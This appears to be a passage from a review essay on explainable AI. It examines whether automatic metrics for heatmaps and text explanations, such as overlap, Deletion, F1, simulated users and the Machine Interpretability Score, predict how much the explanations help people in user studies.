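The ranking of the methods also depends on the mix of photographs. Nguyen and colleagues estimated accuracy on unaltered photographs in their natural proportions, where most labels are right. On dogs, showing users the nearest images now gave the highest accuracy, 82.9%, ahead of the 81.1% from a rule that accepts any label with at least 50% confidence. Easy, correctly labelled photographs make up about 71% of this mix, and users who saw the nearest images accepted 97% of those labels, compared with 87% for users who saw only confidence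 scores. But they caught fewer of the wrong labels on unaltered dog photographs (33% against 42%). A study that uses team accuracy as its target measure must therefore specify how often the classifier is wrong, because a method that makes people more trusting will score well when errors are rare.

### How well overlap predicted accuracy

Nguyen and colleagues used each metric to score the GradCAM and Extremal Perturbation heatmaps for the 150 correctly labelled photographs in each dataset. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between each metric's scores and the accuracy of the people who had seen those heatmaps.

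| Heatmaps | IoU | Localization | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM, ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| GradCAM, dogs; Extremal Perturbation, both datasets | −0.12 to 0.07 | −0.12 to 0.07 | −0.12 to 0.07 |

Even at the highest correlation, 0.22, IoU accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy between photographs. With 150 photographs, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation is roughly 0.06 to 0.37. The 0.15 and the nine coefficients in the second row are all compatible with zero. People often answered correctly even when the heatmap barely overlapped the object, presumably because they could see the object themselves.

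The restriction to correctly labelled photographs limits what the correlations can show. Annotators had drawn rectangles only around the object named by the true label, so there was nothing to compare with a heatmap for a wrong label. But when every label is right, the correct answer is always yes, and accuracy is just the share of people who accepted the label. The correlations therefore show whether better overlap made people more willing to agree with a correct classifier, but not whether it helped anyone catch a mistake, which is a large part of what an explanation is for.

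The human scores were also noisy because only about two people saw each photograph with each kind of help, which pulls correlations towards zero. GradCAM users answered correctly about 89% of the time on correctly labelled ImageNet photographs. If the true share of correct answers varies around that average with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between photographs, a true correlation of 0.36 would shrink to about 0.22 when estimated from two answers per photograph. The same correction would raise a measured correlation of 0.07 only to about 0.11, so noise is unlikely to explain the weak correlations in every setting.

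Another possible explanation is that the heatmaps hardly affected people's decisions. If people do about as well with a heatmap as without one, no measure of heatmap quality can predict much of their accuracy. The ImageNet results fit this explanation, since GradCAM users scored within 0.2 percentage points of people who saw only the confidence score. In that case, the low correlations would reflect the choice of task as much as the quality of the metrics.

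*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of 68 user studies, supports this concern. Müller found that heatmaps rarely helped people classify images but helped fairly consistently when people had to detect a bias in the classifier. Overlap metrics might be an even worse guide to usefulness on that second task, because a heatmap that reveals a classifier's reliance on the background would help someone looking for the bias but score badly on overlap. Müller also found that automated metrics typically disagree with results from people using the heatmaps, although only 14 of the 68 studies made this comparison.

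However, explanations can affect how well people do the original task. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) tested classifiers that match parts of a photograph with parts of labelled examples. These explanations helped people reject wrong labels more accurately than any other method tested, and human-AI teams could be more accurate than either people or the classifier alone. Repeating the metric test with explanations that affect people's decisions this much would be more informative.

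In the 2021 study, Nguyen and colleagues computed correlations across individual photographs, so the results resemble segment-level agreement in translation. They don't show whether a method with better average overlap is a better choice overall. The study scored only two attribution methods, so there was only one pair to rank, and the two did not differ significantly in team accuracy on ImageNet.

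Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, compared whole methods, but with a masking score instead of an overlap score. They used three attribution methods to choose the most important pixels in photographs of faces, hid the rest, and asked 62 people whether each face was happy or angry. People were consistently most accurate with one method and least accurate with another, but the classifier's accuracy on the same masked images gave no clear ranking. However, the human task measured how recognisable the remaining pixels were to people, and a method could do well on that without helping anyone understand the classifier.

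### The same problem in text

Researchers who work on text also score explanations by comparing them with human annotations. A standard test is HotpotQA, in which a system answers a question from ten Wikipedia extracts and selects the sentences that support its answer. Annotators have marked the sentences needed for the correct answer. Precision is the share of the system's selected sentences that annotators also marked, and recall is the share of the marked sentences that the system selected. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

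For example, one question is about the area of the desert around the town of Ghanzi. A system correctly answers 900,000 km² and selects two sentences, one placing Ghanzi in the Kalahari and an irrelevant one about the town. It has found one of the two sentences annotators marked, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. But the sentence it missed gives the area, so a reader can't check the answer.

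*F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2020) tested whether F1 predicts how well people judge a system's answers. This is close to the target measure in the image study. Forty people each judged 25 answers from one of three systems or from the human annotations. The table compares the three systems on joint F1, which covers both the answer and the explanation, and on LocA, a new score that rewards answers that appear in the selected sentences.

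| System | Joint F1 | LocA | Correct judgments, relative to baseline | Wrong answers accepted, relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52.5 | 60.5 | – | – |
| Answers only from the sentences it selects | 50.7 | 70.6 | +9.2% | −9.3% |
| Training penalty for mismatched explanations | 49.7 | 67.9 | +10.8% | −6.4% |

Joint F1 ranks the systems in the reverse order of how well people judged them, while LocA correctly predicts which systems led people to accept fewer wrong answers. But with only three systems, a meaningless score would produce a perfect match or reversal one time in three. Schuff and colleagues compared 19 scores with 10 measures of human performance, so many of the matches could be accidental.

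They also give a reason, independent of these rankings, to expect F1 to fail. The annotations cover only the correct answer. If a system gives a wrong answer and selects the sentence that led to the error, F1 gives the explanation no credit, even though the user needs to see that sentence. Rectangles drawn only around the correct object have the same limitation.

*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) is a larger study that avoids the problem of having too few systems. It collected ratings from 75 crowdworkers for ten systems from the public HotpotQA ranking and five artificial ones, such as one that pairs correct answers with random sentences. Most of the Kendall's tau values between automatic scores and human ratings were below 0.5. Schuff and colleagues calculated these values per crowdworking task, so they include differences between individual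 raters.

The published averages for the ten real systems give a more varied result. Across the 45 pairs of systems, tau between joint F1 and the average rating is 0.60 for general usability, 0.40 for whether explanations help people understand how the system reached its answer, and only 0.07 for whether explanations help people decide if an answer is correct. Joint F1 may predict usability because it also rewards correct answers. The rating with the lowest tau is the closest to the task in the two team studies, but that tau is imprecise because each system had five raters and most averages are close together.

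Correct answers paired with the human-marked sentences have a perfect F1 by definition, but seven of the ten real systems received higher usability ratings. Correct answers paired with every sentence in the extracts, about 41 on average, had a joint F1 of 0.12 but were rated about as usable as those paired with the human-marked sentences.

Schuff and colleagues also found that the correlation between joint F1 and the ratings fell over time, from moderately positive to low or negative. They attribute the decline to developers optimising for the score. That is plausible, but each 12-month window can contain only some of the ten systems, and correlations over so few systems are as unstable here as they were for translation.

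Noise in human ratings doesn't by itself explain why automatic scores correlate weakly with them. In a 2021 study that Schuff and colleagues cite, Clinciu and colleagues compared 11 automatic scores with human ratings of written explanations. The best score had an average Spearman correlation of 0.39 with the human ratings, while the human ratings for clarity and informativeness had a correlation of 0.82 with each other.

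### Recent evidence on other metrics

Two studies report similar gaps for other kinds of explanation, though neither repeats the overlap test. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) examined explanations that show what would have to change for a model to give a different output. Individual metrics correlated weakly with human ratings, the results varied between datasets, and combining metrics did not reliably help. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) tested explanations that divide a prediction among its input features. Analysts did not report greater clarity or confidence when explanations scored better on standard metrics, and they reported less confidence when explanations used fewer features. Both studies rely at least partly on people's impressions, which may differ from how well the explanations help them.

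*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) removes the uncertainty about the metric by using explanations whose correctness is known. Its 200 participants predicted the decisions of a simulated AI from explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. Some of these differences in correctness did not affect how well people predicted the decisions. Even a perfect measure of correctness could therefore fail to identify which of two explanations will help people more.

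## Faithfulness scores and people's ability to predict a model

If an explanation teaches someone how a model works, that person should get better at predicting the model's output on new inputs. Researchers call the share of outputs that people predict correctly "simulation accuracy". It differs from the accuracy of human-AI teams because people have to anticipate the model's mistakes, so recognising what is in a photograph isn't enough to do well.

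*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether faithfulness metrics for image heatmaps predict how useful the heatmaps are, as measured by simulation accuracy. In data from 1,150 online participants, the metrics were poor predictors. However, the comparison covers only six attribution methods, so it is less conclusive than it might seem from the number of participants.

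### Teaching people to predict a classifier

Colin and colleagues chose three scenarios, each with a classifier that picks one of two labels:

- **Husky or wolf.** The training photographs were biased, so the classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass. Explanations should help people discover the bias.
- **Leaves.** The classifier separates two plant families that people can't tell apart by leaf shape. It appears to rely on fine details such as veins and edges, which explanations should help people notice.
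- **Foxes.** A standard ImageNet classifier often confuses red foxes with kit foxes. Explanations should help people understand why it fails.

Each participant went through the following steps:

1. The participant studied five photographs together with the classifier's label for each. Most groups also saw a heatmap.
2. The participant saw seven new photographs without heatmaps and predicted the classifier's label for each. The five studied examples stayed available, so that the test did not depend on memory.
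3. The participant repeated both steps twice with new photographs.

In the husky and fox scenarios, the classifier was right on half of the photographs. Someone who ignored the classifier and named the animal would therefore score 50%.

Colin and colleagues hid the heatmaps during the test because an explanation can reveal the answer. If a method coloured the whole image red for "wolf" and blue for "husky", people who saw its heatmaps during the test would predict every label correctly without learning how the classifier works. With the heatmaps hidden, people can only do well by working out a rule from the examples they studied and applying it to new ones.

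Each scenario had eight groups of about 30 people. Six groups saw heatmaps from different attribution methods, and a baseline group saw none. The eighth group served as a control and saw heatmaps that mark visually striking areas without using the classifier. Any heatmap might help people by making them look at the photographs more carefully. If that were the whole benefit, the control heatmaps would help as much as those from the attribution methods.

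After screening out people who failed attention checks or misunderstood the instructions, Colin and colleagues analysed results from 723 participants.

### The Utility score

The Utility score is people's simulation accuracy after studying with explanations, divided by the baseline group's accuracy. A score of 1 means the explanations made no difference. Colin and colleagues define the overall score as the area under the curve of these ratios across the three sessions, and their published values match a simple average of the three ratios. The calculation for Grad-CAM in the husky scenario is as follows.

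| Session | Accuracy with Grad-CAM | Accuracy with no heatmap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.6% | 55.7% | 1.39 |
| 2 | 85.7% | 66.2% | 1.29 |
| 3 | 84.1% | 62.9% | 1.34 |
| Average | 82.5% | 61.6% | 1.34 |

The next table gives the scores for all the methods. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement over the baseline.

| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
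| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control (ignores the classifier) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The control heatmaps did not help more than chance could explain in any scenario, so extra attention can't explain the gains from real heatmaps. Colin and colleagues also suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the evidence is weak because the control group scored only 3 percentage points lower than the group with no explanation in the husky scenario, which is about the size of the sampling error.

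Grad-CAM was the most useful method for huskies and wolves but had the lowest score for foxes, where no method helped significantly. Saliency tied for the worst score in the husky scenario and for the best on leaves. Colin and colleagues think the size of the features involved explains these differences. Saliency marks individual pixels, so it can pick out a vein but turns a snowy background into scattered specks. Grad-CAM and Occlusion mark large blocks, which suit a background but blur the details of a leaf.

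When the methods are ranked by session score, 6 of the 15 pairs have the same order for huskies and leaves, 8 have opposite orders, and 1 is tied on leaves. Kendall's tau is about −0.13, so a method's usefulness in one scenario poorly predicted its usefulness in the other. Any metric that gave each method one fixed score would have misranked some methods in at least one scenario.

### How the Deletion metric works

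Deletion is a removal metric that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced along with a new attribution method. It works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels from most to least important according to the heatmap.
2. Remove them in that order, a few at a time, by setting them to a constant value such as grey.
3. After each removal, record the probability that the classifier gives to its original label.
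4. Plot this probability against the share of pixels removed and calculate the area under the curve.

A small area is good, because it means that the probability fell quickly. Suppose two heatmaps of the same photograph give these results.

| Pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Heatmap B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.54 |

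Heatmap A is better on Deletion. Colin and colleagues report 1 minus the area under the curve, so that higher is better, which gives 0.69 for A and 0.46 for B.

Petsiuk and colleagues deliberately kept human judgement out of their Deletion metric, because scoring a heatmap by its overlap with human annotations penalises it for correctly showing that the model relied on the background. This is a good argument for Deletion as a measure of faithfulness, but it is no reason to expect people to learn more from heatmaps with better scores.

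The details of the procedure also affect which heatmaps do well. Petsiuk and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with constant values because classifiers can often fill in small blurred regions from their surroundings. Their other metric, Insertion, starts from a blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so a larger area under the curve is better. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) notes that heatmaps with sharply defined regions score better on Deletion, while more spread-out ones score better on Insertion. Both metrics use only the ranking of the pixels, but people also see how bright each region is. Two heatmaps with the same ranking but different contrast would get identical scores and could look very different to a participant.

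Removal tests are still common. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, lists them first among several "inequivalent" ways to measure faithfulness.

### Deletion compared with Utility

Colin and colleagues compared each method's Deletion score with its Utility in every scenario. They describe the relationship as weak and possibly negative. In the two scenarios where heatmaps helped, the least useful methods were among the best on Deletion. In an appendix, they report that Insertion and μFidelity predicted Utility no better. μFidelity measures whether removing random groups of pixels changes the output as much as the heatmap implies.

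These results give researchers no reason to use Deletion scores to choose which heatmaps to show people, but they are too imprecise to show that the scores are useless. With six methods, a correlation must be above about 0.81 or below about −0.81 to be statistically significant. A measured correlation of zero is compatible with any true value between those limits, so a moderately useful metric could easily have looked useless.

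Most of the usable evidence comes from the husky scenario, where the scores range from 1.06 to 1.34. No heatmap helped with the foxes, so differences in Utility there are probably mostly noise. On leaves, five of the six methods have scores within 0.03 of each other. With about 30 people answering 21 questions each, the standard error of the difference between two methods is also about 0.03, even if we ignore differences in skill between participants, so no metric could reliably predict the order of those five.

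Pooling all 18 scores gives a larger sample but mixes differences between methods with differences between scenarios. Utility also has a different maximum in each scenario, because it is measured relative to the baseline group's accuracy. That group averaged 75% on leaves, so perfect predictions would score 1.33 there, compared with 1.62 for huskies. Grad-CAM scored 1.34 on huskies, which is above the maximum for leaves.

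A more general reason to expect a loose relationship is that, as Colin and colleagues point out, a complete list of a network's parameters would be a perfectly faithful explanation that nobody could use. A simplified explanation is easier to follow but may leave out or misstate part of what the model does. The most useful explanation probably lies between these extremes, so past some point, making an explanation more faithful could make it less useful.

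### Complexity and perceptual similarity

Colin and colleagues then looked for other properties that might explain when heatmaps help. They measured a heatmap's complexity by its size as a JPEG file, since simpler images compress into smaller files. In the husky scenario, simpler heatmaps were strongly associated with higher Utility. The leaf results were inconclusive, and the fox heatmaps were not noticeably more complex than the others, so complexity can't explain why they failed to help.

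Their preferred explanation is that a heatmap shows which parts of an image influence a classifier, but not which features of those parts matter. If a heatmap marks the ears of both red foxes and kit foxes, for example, people still don't know what about the ears distinguishes the two classes for the classifier. To test this, they cut out the patches that each method marked as most important and used a neural network to estimate how similar the patches from the two classes would look to a person. If the explanation is right, heatmaps should help less when the patches look alike.

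The published scores can be used to calculate the correlation between this similarity and Utility.

| Scenario | Correlation with Utility |
|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | −0.97 |
| Leaves | −0.59 |
| Foxes | −0.23 |
| All 18 scores together | −0.75 |

All the correlations have the expected sign, and the one for huskies is significant even with only six methods. The pooled value mostly reflects differences between the scenarios. Fox patches looked more alike than husky and wolf patches, but the scenarios also differ in their classifiers and photographs, and any of these differences could have affected Utility.

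Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps may stop being useful above some threshold of similarity. A fixed threshold is hard to reconcile with their result for Integrated Gradients on leaves, where it helped people significantly even though its similarity of 0.411 was slightly above the highest value for foxes. They also analysed similarity on the same data that raised the question, so the idea needs testing on new scenarios.

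A follow-up by an overlapping team provides a partial test. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) developed explanations that show both what a classifier detects and where. Their method finds recurring visual patterns in the network's internal activity, illustrates each with example image patches, and marks where it occurs in a photograph. When a classifier labelled a photograph of an astronaut "shovel", the method picked out patterns resembling dirt and ski trousers, both common in photographs of people shovelling.

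With the same procedure and scenarios, CRAFT scored 1.53 for huskies and 1.15 for leaves, higher than any heatmap, but only 0.87 for foxes. If the missing "what" were the main obstacle, CRAFT should have helped most with the foxes. Either its patterns did not capture the relevant differences between the foxes, or people need something else to predict that classifier's mistakes. Fel and colleagues also used deletion and insertion curves to choose how to rank their patterns, although several of them had worked on the study that questioned those metrics.

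### Other comparisons of removal metrics with people

In Biessmann and Refiano's experiment, masked photographs of faces gave a clear ranking of methods for people but not for a classifier. Their earlier, more detailed paper on the experiment, *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019), shows that the classifier was right on about 59% of the dataset's 114 happy and angry faces. Always answering "happy" would have been right on 61%. A classifier this weak may have had little consistent behaviour for any method to explain, so the lack of a clear ranking may be only weak evidence about the metric.

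The earlier paper also reports a drawback of the most helpful method, Guided Backpropagation. When the classifier was wrong, people tended to give the same wrong answer more often with this method than with the others. The heatmaps may have shown people what misled the classifier. That would help them predict the classifier but make them worse at naming the emotion, so the same method could rank first on one measure and last on the other.

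Evidence from text is somewhat more favourable to removal metrics. Dong Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, asked crowdworkers to guess a classifier's output from a text with the most important words highlighted. Their performance correlated moderately with metrics based on deleting words, such as the share of words that must be deleted, in order of importance, before the classifier's output changes.

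| How the explanation chose important words in film reviews | Words deleted before the answer changed |
|---|---|
| At random | 68.4% |
| LIME with 500 samples | 19.7% |
| LIME with 5,000 samples | 6.6% |
| Deleting one word at a time | 6.4% |
| Gradient | 6.4% |

LIME approximates the model near one input with a simple weighted sum, and gets more accurate as it samples more altered versions of the input. A moderate correlation may be less encouraging than it sounds because the random explanations in the table are an extreme outlier, like the very poor systems that inflated correlations in machine translation. A metric could get a moderate correlation just by separating random highlighting from real methods, even if it couldn't distinguish the three best methods. The crowdworkers also saw the highlights while guessing, so the highlights could have given away the answer.

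Nguyen also found that, for film reviews, the share of words deleted correlated strongly with the classifier's confidence (Spearman correlations of 0.81 to 0.93 for the real methods). When the classifier is very confident, more words must be deleted to change its answer, however good the explanation is. A low score for one text may therefore reflect an uncertain classifier more than a good explanation. Comparing methods on the same texts avoids this problem.

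### Ratings and simulation accuracy

Asking people how good an explanation is can be an easier alternative to measuring simulation accuracy. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) collected both measures from 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of two models, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000.

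Hase and Bansal used two tests. In forward simulation, students studied 16 examples and predicted the model's output on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In counterfactual simulation, students saw an input and the model's output, and predicted what the model would do with an edited version of the input. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

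An explanation can be accurate but unhelpful. In one example, the model rated a review containing the word "bittersweet" as positive, and the explanation method Anchor correctly identified this word as enough to make a positive output very likely. An edited version of the review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed a few other words, and the model's output became negative. Anchor's explanation applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so it didn't help students predict the output for the edited version. Across all the explanation methods, only 7 of 13 predictions for this review were correct.

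Few methods clearly helped. LIME raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on the income model (95% confidence interval 2 to 20) but by only 1 point on film reviews. Explanations based on a similar known example raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 10 points (1 to 18). The 11-point and 10-point gains were the only significant results among 20 comparisons, and one would be expected by chance. Colin and colleagues also object that the same students always made predictions without explanations first, so practice may have contributed to the gains. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), a model trained to do the forward test as a simulated participant also did best with LIME, which gives the LIME result some support.

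The students rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed why the system "thought what it did". Hase and Bansal then estimated how much more often students were right in the counterfactual test when they rated the explanation 5 instead of 4. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.9 to 5.2 percentage points for film reviews and from −2.6 to 5.3 for income. They found no evidence that ratings predict accuracy, but did not claim that the two are unrelated. Both intervals include a 5-point increase. If every step on the scale added that much, accuracy would be roughly 30 points higher at a rating of 7 than at a rating of 1, so the relationship could still be substantial.

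The average results for the five explanation methods are no more decisive. Kendall's tau between a method's average rating and its average gain in accuracy is 0.4 for film reviews and 0.2 for income. With five methods, a tau of at least 0.4 occurs by chance about a quarter of the time. The clearest mismatch was the method that combined the other four, which was among the best rated for both models but did not significantly improve accuracy on either.

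### Whether prediction is the right target

Simulation accuracy can itself be a proxy metric. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) includes it among seven metrics for language model explanations, calculated as the gain in a predictor's accuracy when it is given the explanation. People who use an AI system to make decisions can usually already see its output, so they need to judge whether to accept it rather than predict it.

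Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested whether results on a prediction task also hold when people make their own decisions. Participants saw photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged, with 75% accuracy, whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. Its explanations were either four photographs of meals it treated as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the other, 102 people made their own decision, 65 of them with the AI's recommendation and both kinds of explanation.

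| Measure | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at predicting the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Trust during the prediction task (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Accuracy of decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy of decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust during the decision task (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |

People's accuracy at predicting the AI did not differ between the explanations, but people making decisions caught significantly more of the AI's errors when they saw similar meals than when they saw ingredient lists. People trusted the AI more with similar meals when predicting it, and more with ingredient lists when making decisions. Their stated preferences followed the same pattern, so people making decisions preferred ingredient lists even though they were more likely to accept a wrong recommendation with them. Buçinca and colleagues repeated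 both experiments with almost the same design and got the same main results.

They suggest that people who have to predict an AI must study its explanations, whereas people making a decision can skip them and accept the recommendation. A small follow-up fits this account. When 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, which probably made them pay more attention, 8 preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the prediction task.

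The evidence against prediction tasks is narrower than the paper's title implies. The paper compared only two kinds of explanation, so there was only one pair to rank. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between them in either task, so the two experiments agree on that measure. They differ on how often people caught errors and how much people trusted and liked each version.

The prediction task also differed from the one Colin and colleagues used. Participants saw the explanation for the answer they were predicting, so they could succeed by reading it carefully without learning any general rule about the AI. Predicting new cases without explanations may be a better guide to real decisions, but none of these experiments compared the two tasks. For someone looking for a bias before a model is deployed, predicting its behaviour on new cases is close to the goal, so Utility in the husky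 scenario is a reasonable target measure. For someone deciding whether to accept a recommendation, the more relevant measure is how often they accept correct advice and reject wrong advice.

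## Trained models as stand-ins for human participants

Researchers designed the metrics in the last two sections around an idea of what a good explanation should do, and only later compared them with people's performance. Another approach is to build a program that takes the same test as the human participants, then check whether it does well when given the same explanations. Metrics built this way have agreed much better with human results.

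### Simulated users

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues call their version of this approach SimEvals, for "simulated evaluations". A user study can usually cover only a few explanation methods, and SimEvals are meant to help researchers choose them. The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a question that users must answer, and generate many examples of it. Each example contains the information a participant would see, including any explanation, and the correct answer.
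2. For each explanation method, train a small neural network, called the agent, to predict the answers.
3. Measure each agent's accuracy on new examples.

Chen and colleagues compared agents with people on three tasks. The first was to predict whether a model would put someone's income above $50,000. The human results for this task came from the students in Hase and Bansal's study.

In the second task, online workers saw a piece of furniture's height, length and price, usually with an importance score for each measurement. They judged whether making the item longer would raise the price that a model gave it. In the third, they looked at plots of an income model's behaviour and judged whether its training data had a fault that replaced some high earners' ages with the average age. Each of these two tasks had 80 participants, 20 for each explanation setting, who answered 15 practice questions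 with feedback and then 15 test questions without it.

The explanation methods include SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input features, and a generalized additive model (GAM), which predicts by adding up a separate contribution from each feature. The table shows the agents' accuracy with the largest amount of data tested.

| Task | Explanation | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
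| Predict the output | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| Predict the output | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Effect of extra length | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| Effect of extra length | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| Effect of extra length | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| Effect of extra length | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Find the data fault | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| Find the data fault | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| Find the data fault | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
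| Find the data fault | None | 67.3% | 40.7% |

In both new experiments, the agents did best with the explanations that helped people. People did significantly better with LIME than with anything else on the furniture task, and significantly better with SHAP or GAM than without them on the data fault task. A random ranking would put LIME first on the furniture task one time in four and SHAP and GAM in the top two on the data fault task one time in six, so it would get both right about 4% of the time. The agents' results also reflected that LIME was the best choice for the furniture task and a poor one for the data fault task, which a fixed score for each method could not do.

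Kendall's tau would be misleading for the furniture results. It would be 0, because the agents and people agree on the order of only three of the six pairs. But the three mismatches are all among SHAP, GAM and no explanation, where people did no better than guessing and the differences were not significant. Chen and colleagues advise researchers to act only on statistically significant differences between agents.

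The match on the first task is weaker evidence than it looks because the agent had information that Hase and Bansal's students lacked. The agent saw an explanation of the case it was predicting, and the LIME explanation included LIME's estimate of the model's output. The students predicted new cases without explanations. When Chen and colleagues gave the agent only LIME's feature weights and 16 training examples, as many as the students had studied, it scored 86.3%, compared with 89.2% for Anchors. That difference is within the margin of error, but the agent no longer scored higher with LIME.

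### What an agent's accuracy leaves out

The agents beat people in every setting, by 12 to 36 percentage points. More training data is only part of the reason, since the furniture agent reached 92.9% with LIME after four examples. People's scores with LIME had a standard deviation of 28 points, which suggests some participants worked out how to use the importance scores while others kept guessing.

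In pilot studies, many participants took a positive importance score for length to mean that a longer item would cost more. The score describes how the item's current length contributes to its price, and the price may still fall if the length increases. An agent starts with no meaning for the word "importance" and learns only which numbers go with which answers. Participants also struggled when items had three or more measurements, so the final study used two.

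High agent accuracy therefore shows that the answer can be worked out from the information on the screen, but not that a person will work it out or that the explanation is faithful. An explanation that only revealed the model's output would produce a perfect score on the first task. Chen and colleagues recommend checking faithfulness and stability separately.

Low accuracy is a better reason to drop an explanation, if the agent is good at learning the task. Chen and colleagues replaced their neural network with a learner based on decision trees, and its accuracy with LIME on the furniture task was 48% after 16 examples and 99.6% after 64. LIME was the only explanation that helped people, but a researcher who stopped at 16 examples would have rejected it.

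Agents that don't closely imitate a user study may also give different results from people. Chen and colleagues note that Pruthi and colleagues had earlier measured how much explanations helped one model learn to imitate another, but got significantly different results in their own user study. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) nevertheless cites Pruthi and colleagues to support using an agent as a surrogate for human understanding.

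### Imitating a human test of image features

The most thorough validation of this kind concerns single units (neurons or channels) in image networks. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) measured how well people can tell what activates a unit. Participants see nine images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then pick which of two new photographs activates it more, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

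More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine networks, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks. Around 30 people judged each unit. When the example images were real photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues published the data so that others could develop automatic measures.

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) proposed an index based on how similar a unit's five most activating images are to one another. To check the idea, they built a simulated participant that picks whichever new photograph is most similar to one of the strongly activating examples. They measured its agreement with people's choices by the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC reached 0.71 in the early layers of one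 network but was lower in later layers. They therefore used the index mainly on an early layer, though in a version of the network trained on different images from those in the human test. They did not validate the index itself against people's choices.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, turned the simulated participant into a metric, the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS). Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between photograph q and a set of example images E. For each question, the program calculates

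D = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)],

where q⁺ is the photograph that activates the unit more, q⁻ is the other one, and E⁺ and E⁻ are the strongly and weakly activating examples. Suppose the similarities of q⁺ to the two sets are 0.6 and 0.3, and those of q⁻ are 0.4 and 0.5. Then D is 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4. A positive value means that the program picks the right photograph. A logistic function converts D into a probability of answering correctly, and the MIS is the average probability over 20 questions. The only number fitted to the human answers controls how fast the probability rises with D, and fitting it took 5% of the units.

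The MIS measures image similarity with DreamSim, a neural network trained partly on people's judgments of which images look alike. The table compares DreamSim with two older similarity measures and reports Pearson correlations between the MIS and people's accuracy.

| Similarity measure | Across single units | Across network averages |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| DISTS | 0.70 | 0.99 |
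| DreamSim | 0.80 | 0.98 |

With about 30 answers per unit, noise in the human scores limits the correlation across units to about 0.82, so DreamSim does almost as well as the data allow. Averaging by network hides the differences between the three measures, because errors on single units cancel out. A researcher who looked only at the averages would have concluded that LPIPS was good enough for judging single units. The averages cover 14 conditions because two of the nine networks appear in several versions of the test. Some of those versions are probably harder, which would spread out the scores and raise the correlation between averages.

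Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel also made predictions before collecting data. In each of two networks, they chose the 42 untested units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest, then gave the human test to 236 new participants. As predicted, people did significantly better on the high-scoring units than on randomly chosen ones, and significantly worse on the low-scoring units. This shows that the metric works on units that played no part in its design. The correlation was 0.85, but choosing extreme units tends to raise a correlation, so this isn't evidence that the metric did better than before.

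The MIS can therefore replace people in this test, at least for image classifiers like those studied. This makes much larger studies possible: Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. They estimate that doing this with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars.

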